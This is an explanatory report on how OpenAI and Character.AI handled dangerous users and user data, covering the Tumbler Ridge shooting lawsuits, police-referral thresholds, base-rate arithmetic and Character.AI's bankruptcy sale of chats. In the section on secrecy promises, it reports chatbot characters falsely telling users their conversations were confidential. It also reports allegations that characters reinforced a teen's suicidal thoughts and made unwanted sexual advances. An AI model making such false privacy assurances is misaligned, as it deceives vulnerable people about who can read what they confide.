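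Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI. They allege that the company's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*) and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In complaints filed on 2 September 2026, plaintiffs also alleged that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, had overruled the investigators.

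Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. He also denied that public relations played any part and said the investigators report to him. His denial does not establish whether the investigators recommended a referral or, if they did, who rejected it. No court has yet tested either side's account.

After the ban, the user opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the police had released her name. O'Leary promised to improve the system. To recognise returning users reliably, OpenAI would probably have to check the identity documents or track the devices of everyone who opens an account.

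Banning her also meant that OpenAI could no longer monitor someone it had just judged to be worrying. If staff had kept the account open and monitored it, they might have seen the danger grow, but they would have been knowingly providing ChatGPT to a person they suspected. Only a referral to police could have brought in someone able to learn more about her than what she typed.

### When OpenAI calls the police

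When OpenAI reviewed the account, it required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" before it would contact the police. In ordinary English, a risk is credible if the person seems to mean what they write and to be able to do it, and imminent if the harm will happen soon. Imminence is a sensible test for an emergency call but works poorly for a plan that develops over months. The shooting came eight months after the June 2025 review, so even a reviewer who knew when it would happen could have said that nothing was imminent.

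O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for referring users to police more flexible "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Staff could now refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

O'Leary's dates suggest that OpenAI had loosened its reporting criteria before the shooting. If so, it could have applied the new criteria to the accounts it had already banned for violence. She does not mention such a review, but under the criteria she describes, it should have led OpenAI to report this user. It would also have intruded little on other users' privacy, since staff would have reopened only accounts that they had already read and judged to break the rules.

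After the shooting, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, refer users in distress to local helplines, and periodically reassess how readily its software flags possible violence. It also promised to be transparent about its reports to the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the resulting process. Classifiers, blocklists and other software flag an account or conversation. Trained reviewers read the flagged material and the surrounding conversation, and consider any relevant pattern of behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to colleagues who assess the risk in more depth. When conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

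That wording is almost the same as the old threshold, but OpenAI now applies it very differently. A user who read the word "imminent" could not guess that the company would report someone whose attack was eight months away. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal a report to the police, and someone it reports may not find out until the police arrive.

### Why self-harm is handled separately

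OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* describes an earlier version of the policy, in which reviewers could report threats against others to the police, while OpenAI offered help to users flagged for self-harm.

The April policy keeps this division and mentions calling the police only for harm to others. If a user seems suicidal, ChatGPT is supposed to offer local crisis resources, encourage the user to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases tell them to seek emergency help. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress without showing them the conversation. The company also announced a feature that would let adults choose someone to be notified if they might need support.

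There are good reasons for the division. Suicidal people may stop confiding in ChatGPT if they expect it to lead to a police visit, and an adult who endangers only himself has a stronger claim to decide who is told than one who endangers others. The number of cases is also a reason, because OpenAI estimated that more than a million people a week express explicit suicidal planning or intent to ChatGPT.

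But one person can belong in both categories. The Tumbler Ridge user killed herself after the attack, and according to a judge, she had told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with mental health issues. A reviewer might offer her a helpline or call the police, depending on whether they saw mainly despair or mainly a threat. OpenAI introduced its parental alerts only in autumn 2025, after the ban, and they would have required her to link her account to a parent's.

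### How many alarms would be false

OpenAI had to decide whom to report among hundreds of millions of users, very few of whom will ever attack anyone. The case for reporting every alarming user therefore looks weaker in advance than it does after a massacre. The following figures are invented, but they show how much the rarity of attackers matters.

Suppose that 800 million people use a chatbot over a year and that one in a million, or 800 people, is planning a serious attack. A good classifier flags 90% of these 800 people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It flags 720 people who are planning an attack, misses 80, and flags about 800,000 who are not planning one.

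Call these three inputs *p* (one in a million), *s* (90%) and *f* (one in 1,000). The chance that a flagged user is dangerous is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result is about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. If the operator sent every flag to the police, officers would visit about 1,100 harmless people for each dangerous one.

Human review greatly improves these odds. Suppose strict reviewers refer 80% of the dangerous people they read about and 1% of the harmless ones, while more lenient reviewers, who don't insist on a target or a date, refer 95% and 5%.

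| Who goes to the police | Dangerous people reported | Harmless people reported | Dangerous people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the classifier flags | 720 | 800,000 | 80 |
| Those whom strict reviewers refer | 576 | 8,000 | 224 |
| Those whom lenient reviewers refer | 684 | 40,000 | 116 |

With strict review, about one referral in 15 concerns a dangerous person. Strict review also raises the number of missed cases from 80 to 224, because reviewers wrongly dismiss some of the dangerous people the classifier flagged. Lenient reviewers report 108 more dangerous people than strict ones do, but they also report 32,000 more harmless people, or nearly 300 for each additional dangerous person.

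Whether that is too many mistaken reports depends partly on what the police do. If they prevented an attack in one of every ten additional correct referrals, there would be about 3,000 mistaken reports for each attack prevented. Some people would accept this to prevent an attack on a school, particularly if most of the reports led only to a polite conversation. The answer also depends heavily on what share of users are dangerous. If it were one in ten million, even strict reviewers would report about 140 harmless people for each dangerous one.

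A large company could afford to have people read the flagged accounts. At ten minutes each, 800,000 accounts would take about 133,000 hours, or roughly 83 people working full time for a year. The bigger problem is that strangers would read the conversations of 800,000 harmless users.

These calculations overstate how reliable reviewers are. Reviewers see much of the same text as the classifier, so they may also mistake a dark short story for a real threat. They also can't search a bedroom, ask a teacher or find out whether the user owns a gun. The police can do some of these things, which is a reason to refer cases that are still doubtful after a careful reading.

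The arithmetic is a strong argument against sending every flag to the police, but it is a much weaker defense of OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account. By the time managers decided, reviewers had read the conversations and some employees wanted to call the police, so this user was much more likely to be dangerous than the average flagged user. The public knows about this account because the case ended in deaths. To estimate how likely the danger was, outsiders would need OpenAI to reveal how many other accounts its staff debated in the same way and what became of those users.

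### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that it knew the shooter was planning a mass attack (The Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). In April, families filed seven suits in a federal court in San Francisco (Michigan Public, 2026). They alleged that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the conversations, and that ChatGPT was a defective product because it did not challenge the shooter or direct her to real-world help. Thirty more plaintiffs, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September.

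British Columbia and the local school board also sued OpenAI on 21 September. Theirs is the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court, according to Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province wants OpenAI to pay public costs such as policing, health care and the replacement of the school. It argues in its complaint, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

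The province relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A student had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the person in danger, which may mean warning her or the police. No court has yet applied this duty to an AI company.

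In some ways the comparison favours the province. A therapist's patient needs confidentiality at least as much as a ChatGPT user does, yet the court decided that a serious danger to someone else could outweigh that need. OpenAI had also taken on part of the therapist's role by telling the public that it looked for threats and reported some of them. The province separately alleges that OpenAI undertook to protect people and then did so carelessly. In *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, the lawyer Kyla Lee points out that the province alleges the company's own people had identified the danger and managers told them to stand down, so it isn't expecting OpenAI to have predicted something unpredictable.

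The comparison is weak in other ways. A therapist has met the patient, can ask questions and is trained to judge the answers, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had text from someone they had never met. *Tarasoff* also involved an identifiable victim to warn, while OpenAI maintains that it saw no credible and imminent plan.

The plaintiffs also have to show that a call to the police would have made a difference. In the *Tarasoff* case, the therapist had told the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. OpenAI has argued that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. That argument is self-interested, but it is fair to ask what the RCMP would have done with a report in June 2025. They would have had eight months to act on it before the shooting.

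Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. His apology doesn't establish that the company had a legal duty to do so. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would report the account today doesn't establish one either, because a company can improve its rules without having broken the law.

### What a broad duty would cost

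A broad duty to warn would harm people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT users talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways. They write thrillers, ask about the news, and describe revenge they will never take. If the company reports such a person by mistake, police may arrive at a frightened teenager's home expecting a killer. The visit could end badly, and even if it didn't, a record of it could follow the teenager.

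Other users might then say less. A sensible reply, or a suggestion to see a doctor, could help someone who has violent thoughts but hasn't decided to act. If he expects OpenAI to report him, he may leave ChatGPT for a product with no monitoring, and OpenAI would then know less about the people it was most worried about. Some AI Dungeon players moved to a competitor when Latitude began reading their stories.

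It is harder to say how many people would react this way. In *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit*, Michael Harvey (2026), British Columbia's privacy commissioner, cited a survey in which three-quarters of Canadians were less willing to share personal information with organisations than five years before. About half had deleted an account over privacy concerns. The survey is evidence that people withdraw when they distrust a company, but the questions he cited weren't about the police or what people tell chatbots.

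The threat of lawsuits could also lead operators to report too many people or monitor too little. A company that can be sued for a missed attack, but rarely for a mistaken report, has reason to send the police far too many names. If it can be sued because its staff read a conversation and misjudged it, it also has reason to stop reading. Latitude already promises players that it doesn't read their private stories without permission. A duty that depends on what staff have seen would expose companies that look least to the fewest lawsuits, unless the law also required companies to look for threats.

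A narrower duty to report would avoid much of this. It could apply only when trained reviewers have read the conversation and concluded that the user poses a credible threat to other people, and managers couldn't overrule them for the company's convenience. If the plaintiffs' account is right, OpenAI would have breached even this duty. If staff were divided, the answer is less clear, because letting any one worried employee call the police would bring back many of the mistaken reports that human review is supposed to prevent.

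Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that governments should require companies to report violent threats, because only people who profit from the product now examine its safety systems. Kwon defends his staff as professionals who care deeply about safety. Both could be right, since investigators who care about safety may still work for managers whose interests differ from the public's.

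### The dispute over the records

Judging OpenAI's decision requires knowing what its reviewers saw, but the company has resisted disclosure in several ways. British Columbia asked for the shooter's chat logs, and Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, told reporters in September that OpenAI had refused to hand them over.

The province's independent privacy commissioner had separately asked OpenAI for information about its policies and practices and about ChatGPT's interactions with the shooter. According to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026), the company did not comply. The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI in September to produce the information. By the end of October, OpenAI had asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order.

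The commissioner's investigation is mainly about how ChatGPT uses personal information in its replies, and whether that use is appropriate given that the replies may influence what people do, rather than about the lack of a report to the police. This is a privacy question even if no employee reads the conversation, because a chatbot that uses what a troubled user has told it may either comfort her or encourage her.

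OpenAI also wants the lawsuits moved to British Columbia. It argued in its motion that the victims, police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are there, where a Californian court can't summon them as witnesses (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). Niki Sharma replied that the decision not to report the account was made in the United States. Californian records and witnesses can show why OpenAI didn't call the police, but witnesses in British Columbia are needed to establish what the police could have done.

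OpenAI and Altman asked the court in San Francisco to keep the chat logs sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that they had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in seeing the logs. She also called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published much of the material.

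Corley rejected OpenAI's supporting arguments. The company had pointed to the RCMP's continuing investigation, but the RCMP had not asked for the logs to be sealed. It had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed sealing, and more than a month had passed without anyone there claiming a privacy interest. It had also cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, but she found OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT.

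She ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The two sides have 14 days to propose how to file those under seal. The plaintiffs had also asked her to black out possible sexual content involving a minor. She declined, because a central issue in the case is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor.

The logs contain ChatGPT's replies as well as the user's words, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to want them sealed, even if it publicly cited only her privacy. The user, who had the clearest privacy interest, is dead, as are her mother and brother. But if later courts agree that the Stored Communications Act doesn't protect conversations with a chatbot, other ChatGPT users who are sued or die will have one less legal protection against what they typed becoming public.

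## Character.AI: from open-ended roleplay to the sale of chat histories

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and wants to sell the app with its adult users' chat histories. A bankruptcy court in Delaware must decide what happens to the conversations of millions of people, whereas the judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits ordered the release of one dead user's conversations with ChatGPT.

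### Characters written by users

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* explains that users create characters and can publish them for others to talk to. A user writes a name, a greeting and a description of the character's personality, and an AI model plays the part. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that the company stores every exchange on its servers. This lets people keep talking to the same character for months.

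Character.AI's founders openly said that users should decide what the product was for, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*. A company that takes this view can't easily call any use unintended, though it can still fail to predict one. Character.AI had an unusually easy way to find out what people wanted, because users published characters with names that anyone could read. Popular ones included "Cold Mafia Husband" and various versions of "Hot Teacher". Users came up with these roles themselves, whereas Replika's subscribers had picked "partner" from a menu that Luka wrote.

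Journalists at Futurism found user-written characters devoted to paedophilia, suicide, self-harm and coaching people in eating disorders, all of them open to minors. They also found simulations of school shootings and imitations of real killers and their victims. If outsiders could find these by searching the site, the company could too, without reading private conversations.

The company could learn less from the names about what happened once a conversation began. A user might open a chat with a "therapist" as a joke, or confide in a cartoon pirate. Users also complained on Reddit, as Replika's reviewers had, that characters made sexual advances in conversations that had nothing to do with sex. To learn about these advances, the company needed complaints or the chats themselves.

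### Therapists, husbands and two hours a day

Many people used the characters as friends, mentors and therapists, and told them about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Others wanted romance, often with a cruel but handsome husband or in a plot about a forced marriage. The two uses can overlap, since people may confide in a romantic character as much as they would in a therapist character.

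Customers spent an average of two hours a day on Character.AI, far longer than people in OpenAI's four-week trial spent with ChatGPT. The two-hour figure comes from a court filing by the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, as reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. Of these, 244 also donated chats, which comprised 4,363 sessions and 413,509 messages, or about 95 messages a session. The study compared three kinds of evidence about how people used the product: their main reason for using it, their description of their relationship with the characters, and the transcripts.

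People with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to the characters for companionship. Those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they chatted intensively, revealed a lot about themselves or had little support from other people. The researchers concluded that the chatbots did not fully substitute for human company.

The survey can't establish that the characters made anyone unhappy, because unhappy people may look for companions. But it is evidence against the hope that the loneliest users benefit most. The donors also chose to take part, and people with the most embarrassing chats had good reason to withhold them. Unlike the people whose chats are now for sale, the donors knew who would read their conversations and why.

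According to Harrison Dupré, Character.AI said its platform was safe for children aged 13 and over, and teenagers were always a large part of its audience. About 2.1 million of its 21 million US accounts are registered to minors. The share of accounts that children have used must be higher, since some children gave a false age and others have since grown up.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024. He had been talking to a chatbot character based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The family of Juliana Peralta, who killed herself at 13, alleged that her chats had contributed to her death. *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury,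 2026) reports that she had become attached to a character playing Hero, from the video game *Omori*. At least seven families have sued over suicides or damage to users' mental health.

No court has decided whether the characters caused any of this. Chat logs record what a child and a character wrote to each other, but they can't show what the child would have done without the app. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms (Dawn). At the end of July the companies told judges in Colorado that they had signed settlements with minors there and were waiting for court approval, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). Garcia's case ended in October.

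The settlements may have been right for the families, but they removed one way of learning what the company knew. The company had stored these children's messages, and a trial might have established whether its software flagged them, whether anyone read them, and what anyone who did was supposed to do next.

### Closing open-ended chat to teenagers

The company first tried to make conversations safer for teenagers. In December 2024 it announced a separate model for them, with stricter limits on romantic content. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by late November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit it planned to lower in stages. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors'.

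The ban came about 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother sued. The company gave teenagers nearly four weeks' notice, while OpenAI later gave users of GPT-4o 15 days and Luka gave users of Replika none. The notice gave teenagers who had grown attached to a character time to say goodbye, but it also allowed those in danger to keep talking to one.

On 8 January 2026, in the same week as the settlements, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case by a state. Coleman wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The complaint describes a technology that "induces users into divulging their most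 private thoughts and emotions", as quoted in The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*.

In the complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General argued that the company had removed only one feature. Teenagers could still use Stories to set up scenes between characters, and the Attorney General alleged that some of these scenes were explicit and romantic. The ban also applied only to users who reported being under 18, which gave teenagers who wanted to keep a companion a new reason to claim to be adults.

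The company replied that it had gone "much further than the law requires" and that it had been talking to Coleman's office for months before he sued (Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026)). It gave up more by ending open-ended chat for teenagers than it would have by adding another warning, but the change's value depends on how many of them it can identify. Australia's online safety regulator has also questioned the company about how it protects children.

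### Characters that promised to keep secrets

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. In Chapter 11, a company deals with its debts under court supervision, often by selling what it owns. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion. But the long conversations that made its app intimate also made the app expensive to run, and the company's income did not cover its legal fees and the cost of running its models.

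Some of those conversations had begun with a promise of secrecy. When testers from two consumer groups talked to a character posing as a therapist, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) takes the exchange from a notice that attorneys general filed with the court. The US Trustee quoted another chatbot, which called itself a "safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without the user's permission.

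Probably nobody at the company wrote those sentences. A model playing a therapist will produce what therapists usually say, and therapists promise confidentiality. But a person who asks an app whether a conversation is private is asking about the app itself, even if the company has told them that the character answering is fictional. This is an obvious question to ask a therapist, so the company could have tested for it and made every character answer it truthfully.

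The written privacy policy was harder to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that it included the sentence "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Elsewhere, the policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold. A lawyer can reconcile the two by reading the first as a promise not to trade in data while the company is running, but an ordinary reader would more likely take it to mean that the company would never accept money for the chats.

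The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous". The company had also updated it on 1 July 2026, while looking for a buyer. The Trustee therefore wanted the company to produce the earlier versions, show whether they had mentioned transfers in a sale, and explain how it had told users about the changes. Someone who confided in a character in 2023 and then left the app may never have seen the version the company now relies on.

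### Appointing a privacy ombudsman

The wording matters under US bankruptcy law. If a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in breach of its own privacy policy, the court must have a consumer privacy ombudsman appointed, an independent expert who advises the judge on the sale. The appointment is optional if the policy allows the sale.

On 27 October the US Trustee asked for an ombudsman to advise on which data the company could sell and on what terms, and a coalition of states also wanted one. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company answered that its policy already allowed the transfer, and on 30 October the judge, Brendan Shannon, encouraged it to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The court later ordered the appointment, and on 18 November the US Trustee named Lucy L. Thomson.

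That left her 19 days before the sale hearing to review any proposed sale of accounts, chats, sensitive information or AI models. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had the right to use the data. The argument against a pause is that a bankrupt app loses users and money every week, so a long delay could leave less for creditors and might end the service.

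### What the first contract allowed

Two days before Thomson's appointment, Character.AI signed a contract to sell the app, brand, models and chats for $10 million. The buyer was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose its offer as the opening bid for an auction. The name seems to be a joke about how often the characters smirk or feel a pang of something, which suggests that someone behind the bid knew the product.

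At first the public could not learn who was backing the buyer. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name confidential because disclosure might expose the backer's investment strategy, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The company then identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The US Trustee and the ombudsman dropped their objections to the bidder, but that did not settle whether the terms protected users.

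Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order also had to free the buyer from liability for anything that happened in users' chats before the sale. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about user consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators would lapse when the sale closed. The buyer made no promises about privacy or safety after the sale, and a condition of the deal would be broken if the court imposed duties the buyer had not agreed to.

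Buyers of bankrupt companies commonly ask for some of this, because they don't want to inherit lawsuits and can't usefully sue a seller that has no money left. The lack of any commitment to users is harder to excuse. If the buyer planned to run the app in the same way, it could easily have agreed to keep the existing privacy policy.

Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley in October that a buyer would have to follow the old privacy policy until users consented to a new one. The attorneys general, who had seen the contract, later said that this buyer would not have to. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge" (EPIC's *AI Weekly*). She overstates it a little, because a judge can attach conditions to a sale, but in November the users' protection depended on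 whether the judge would do so.

### The objection by 42 attorneys general

Attorneys general had been watching the case from its first week. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 14 October a coalition of 40 gave notice that it wanted any buyer to honour users' decisions to opt out. By late November the coalition had grown to 42, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, and it made a formal, bipartisan objection to the $10 million contract.

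The coalition argued that state law forbids the company to sell this kind of personal information, especially sensitive chats and chats people wrote as minors. Duncan (2026) explains in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that the contract would not have required the buyer to delete a user's data on request. The buyer could also have passed the data to a new owner without telling the users, the states or the court. The coalition wanted the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information.

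The attorneys general also complained that the bidders knew more than the judge. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), Character.AI had told bidders about its safety failures and the legal trouble these might cause. Bidders had good reason to want this information before paying, but the people whose safety was at stake had at least as good a claim to it.

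Removing names would not make the chats anonymous. People who talk to a character for months mention their school, their job, their illnesses and their sister's divorce. Saubestre warned that such details can identify someone, and that AI makes it easier to infer sensitive facts that a user never stated. The buyer would not have needed these details to identify users, because the contract also covered their profiles and IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection.

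### Why the risk scores matter

The proposed sale also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. The company presumably created the scores to find people who were in danger or endangering others. Critics of companion apps often ask for such monitoring, and Character.AI would have deserved criticism if it had done none. But the monitoring also created a second sensitive record about users, which the company could sell along with their chat histories.

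A risk score can do more harm than the chats it came from. Someone who bought millions of conversations would need software and time to find the desperate users, but a buyer with a list of scores could sort users from highest to lowest in seconds. Depending on what the scores measure, the top of the list might be people close to suicide, people the company suspected of abusing children, or people who kept breaking its rules. A lender, employer or blackmailer could misuse any of these lists.

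Users may remember what they told a character and regret it, but they probably don't know that the company scored them, so they can't dispute a mistake. Somebody could have a high score because they wrote a story about a murderer, and anyone who saw only the score wouldn't know that.

Many of the scores may also be wrong, because so few users are in real danger that even a good classifier can flag mostly people who are not. A mistaken flag did little harm while Character.AI used it to offer a helpline number, but it could do far more if a company used the scores to decide whom to lend to.

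Whether such a score counts as personal information depends on which law applies. California law counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of a person. The federal Bankruptcy Code has a narrower definition, which starts from details that customers gave the company, such as a name or an e-mail address. No user gave Character.AI a risk score, so the score fits that definition awkwardly unless it is attached to something that identifies the person, and here it was attached to a profile.

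Transferring the scores could be reasonable if the new owner runs the same app. A user who was suicidal in November may still be suicidal in January, and discarding the scores could leave that person without extra care just as the staff change. But the new owner could calculate fresh scores from new messages, and old scores soon go out of date. An operator could avoid most of the problem by deleting each score after a few weeks unless a reviewer had confirmed it, and by excluding the remaining scores from any sale.

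### The company's reply

The auction ended with a much higher price and different terms. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid worth more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is about $1.30 for each US adult account, and it also covers the app, the brand and the models.

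The company denied in its announcement that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". It said that Smirks and Pangs would continue to run the platform, and that users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said that the buyer would not receive accounts belonging to users under 18 or any associated data. The attorneys general had objected to the earlier version of the deal, so part of their complaint may be out of date.

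The company's argument about continuity deserves to be taken seriously because, for people attached to a character, the chat history holds the details the character uses about them. If the court made the company leave all the histories behind, those users might find that a character with the same name seemed like a stranger, as Replika's users felt in 2023. Some would consider that worse than a change of owner.

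This argument applies only to people who still use the app. Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide in October, but more than 21 million accounts in the United States alone. Even if all of those users had been American, with one account each, at least 9 million US accounts would have been idle that month. The owners of idle accounts gain nothing from a smooth transfer and are the least likely to hear about the sale in time to delete what they wrote.

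The court could separate the two groups by giving the buyer a person's chats only after that person logs in and agrees. Saubestre has called for this kind of consent as a minimum. Active users would spend about a minute answering a question on the screen, and the chats of people who never came back would stay with the seller until someone deleted them. The buyer would probably pay less if it expected to make money from the idle accounts, but that is a weak reason to hand over those users' chats.

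A new owner could keep the app and every character running and also mine the chats for advertising. The company says that Smirks and Pangs is committed to high standards of safety and privacy. Users will be much better protected if the buyer has to put that commitment in the court's order.

### Who counts as a minor

The promise to leave out under-18 accounts depends on whose age the company counts and when. The 2.1 million accounts are those whose owners declared they were under 18. Two large groups of people may have written to a character as children but not be included in that number.

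Some users truthfully declared that they were minors and have since turned 18. Someone who was 15 in the autumn of 2023 is 18 now. If the company goes by age on the day of the sale, it will class that account as an adult's and transfer it, although a child wrote nearly everything in it. Open-ended chat closed to minors in November 2025, so anyone who obeyed the rule and has turned 18 since then wrote all of their earlier open-ended chats as a minor. If the 2.1 million declared minors were spread evenly over the ages from 13 to 17, about 420,000 of them would turn 18 within a year.

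The company could solve this part of the problem without reading anybody's conversations. Software would need only each user's declared date of birth and the date of each message to leave out everything the person wrote before turning 18. The attorneys general's objection already covers such chats, because they referred to conversations that people had as minors, whatever their age now. The company's announcement refers instead to "accounts of under-18 users", which suggests a narrower exclusion, limited to users who are still minors.

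The other group is children who said they were adults. If one in 20 of the accounts registered to adults belonged to such a child, there would be more than 900,000 of these accounts. Because the children's declared dates of birth are false, the company would have to estimate their ages from how they use the app or what they write about, which means analysing adults' private chats as well. This form of age assurance would also produce another inference about every user, with the same risks as the risk scores.

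Even so, the company could help these children without a new search by leaving out any account that its age checks had already marked as a likely minor's, or whose owner had given a younger age and later changed it. It could also leave out doubtful accounts, because an adult mistaken for a child could ask for the chats back, but a child could not recover chats that a buyer had already copied or sold.

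Excluding an account from the sale also doesn't delete its chats. If the chats of 2.1 million minors stay with a bankrupt company, someone will have to store, guard and eventually destroy them, and there may soon be no staff to do it. The company may not be allowed to delete them immediately, because some could be evidence in Kentucky's lawsuit. The court could give the data to an independent custodian with orders to keep only what is needed for the case.

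### Models that learned from the chats

Some of what children wrote may go to the buyer even if their accounts do not. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains its models on users' interactions, and the models are part of the sale. Kentucky alleges that the company trained its models on minors' emotional disclosures, concealed this, and did not get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13. Jones points out that a model may retain personal information from its training data and that people can sometimes recover it.

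How much of the chats anyone could recover from these models is unknown. Models don't store most of their training text word for word, so a buyer would learn far more about a child from a single chat log than from the model. Jones also objects that if the company used the chats unlawfully, it would profit from them by selling the model they had improved, even if no one could recover the chats from it.

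The US Federal Trade Commission has acted on this principle before. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with data on children under 13 from its Kurbo programme. It had earlier imposed a similar order on Everalbum, which had used customers' photographs for face recognition. The attorneys general cited such cases and asked the court to exclude models trained on the most sensitive categories of data.

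Destroying Character.AI's models would hurt the company's creditors and might end the service for adults who depend on it. A narrower remedy may be possible, because the company told the buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If the records are good, the ombudsman could identify which models were trained on minors' chats, and the buyer could retrain or replace only those. The separate $20 million deal that Disney has won raises the same question, because it includes a perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The states objected to that deal too.

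### The position before the hearing

As of 6 December 2026, the court had not approved either sale. Judge Shannon will hear both on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to close them at the end of the month. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs fails, Immersive Holdings LLC has the right to buy the platform instead, so the chats could still be sold even if the court rejected the winning bid.

A court approved a similar sale after the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025. Several states reached agreements with the buyer that set conditions on the sale, while others remained opposed. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri considered their objections and an ombudsman's recommendations before approving it. Judge Shannon could likewise let the app continue on condition that the buyer keeps the old privacy policy, honours deletion requests and does not use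 the old risk scores. The first contract would have let the buyer refuse duties it had not accepted, but a bidder that has more than tripled its offer may agree to some.

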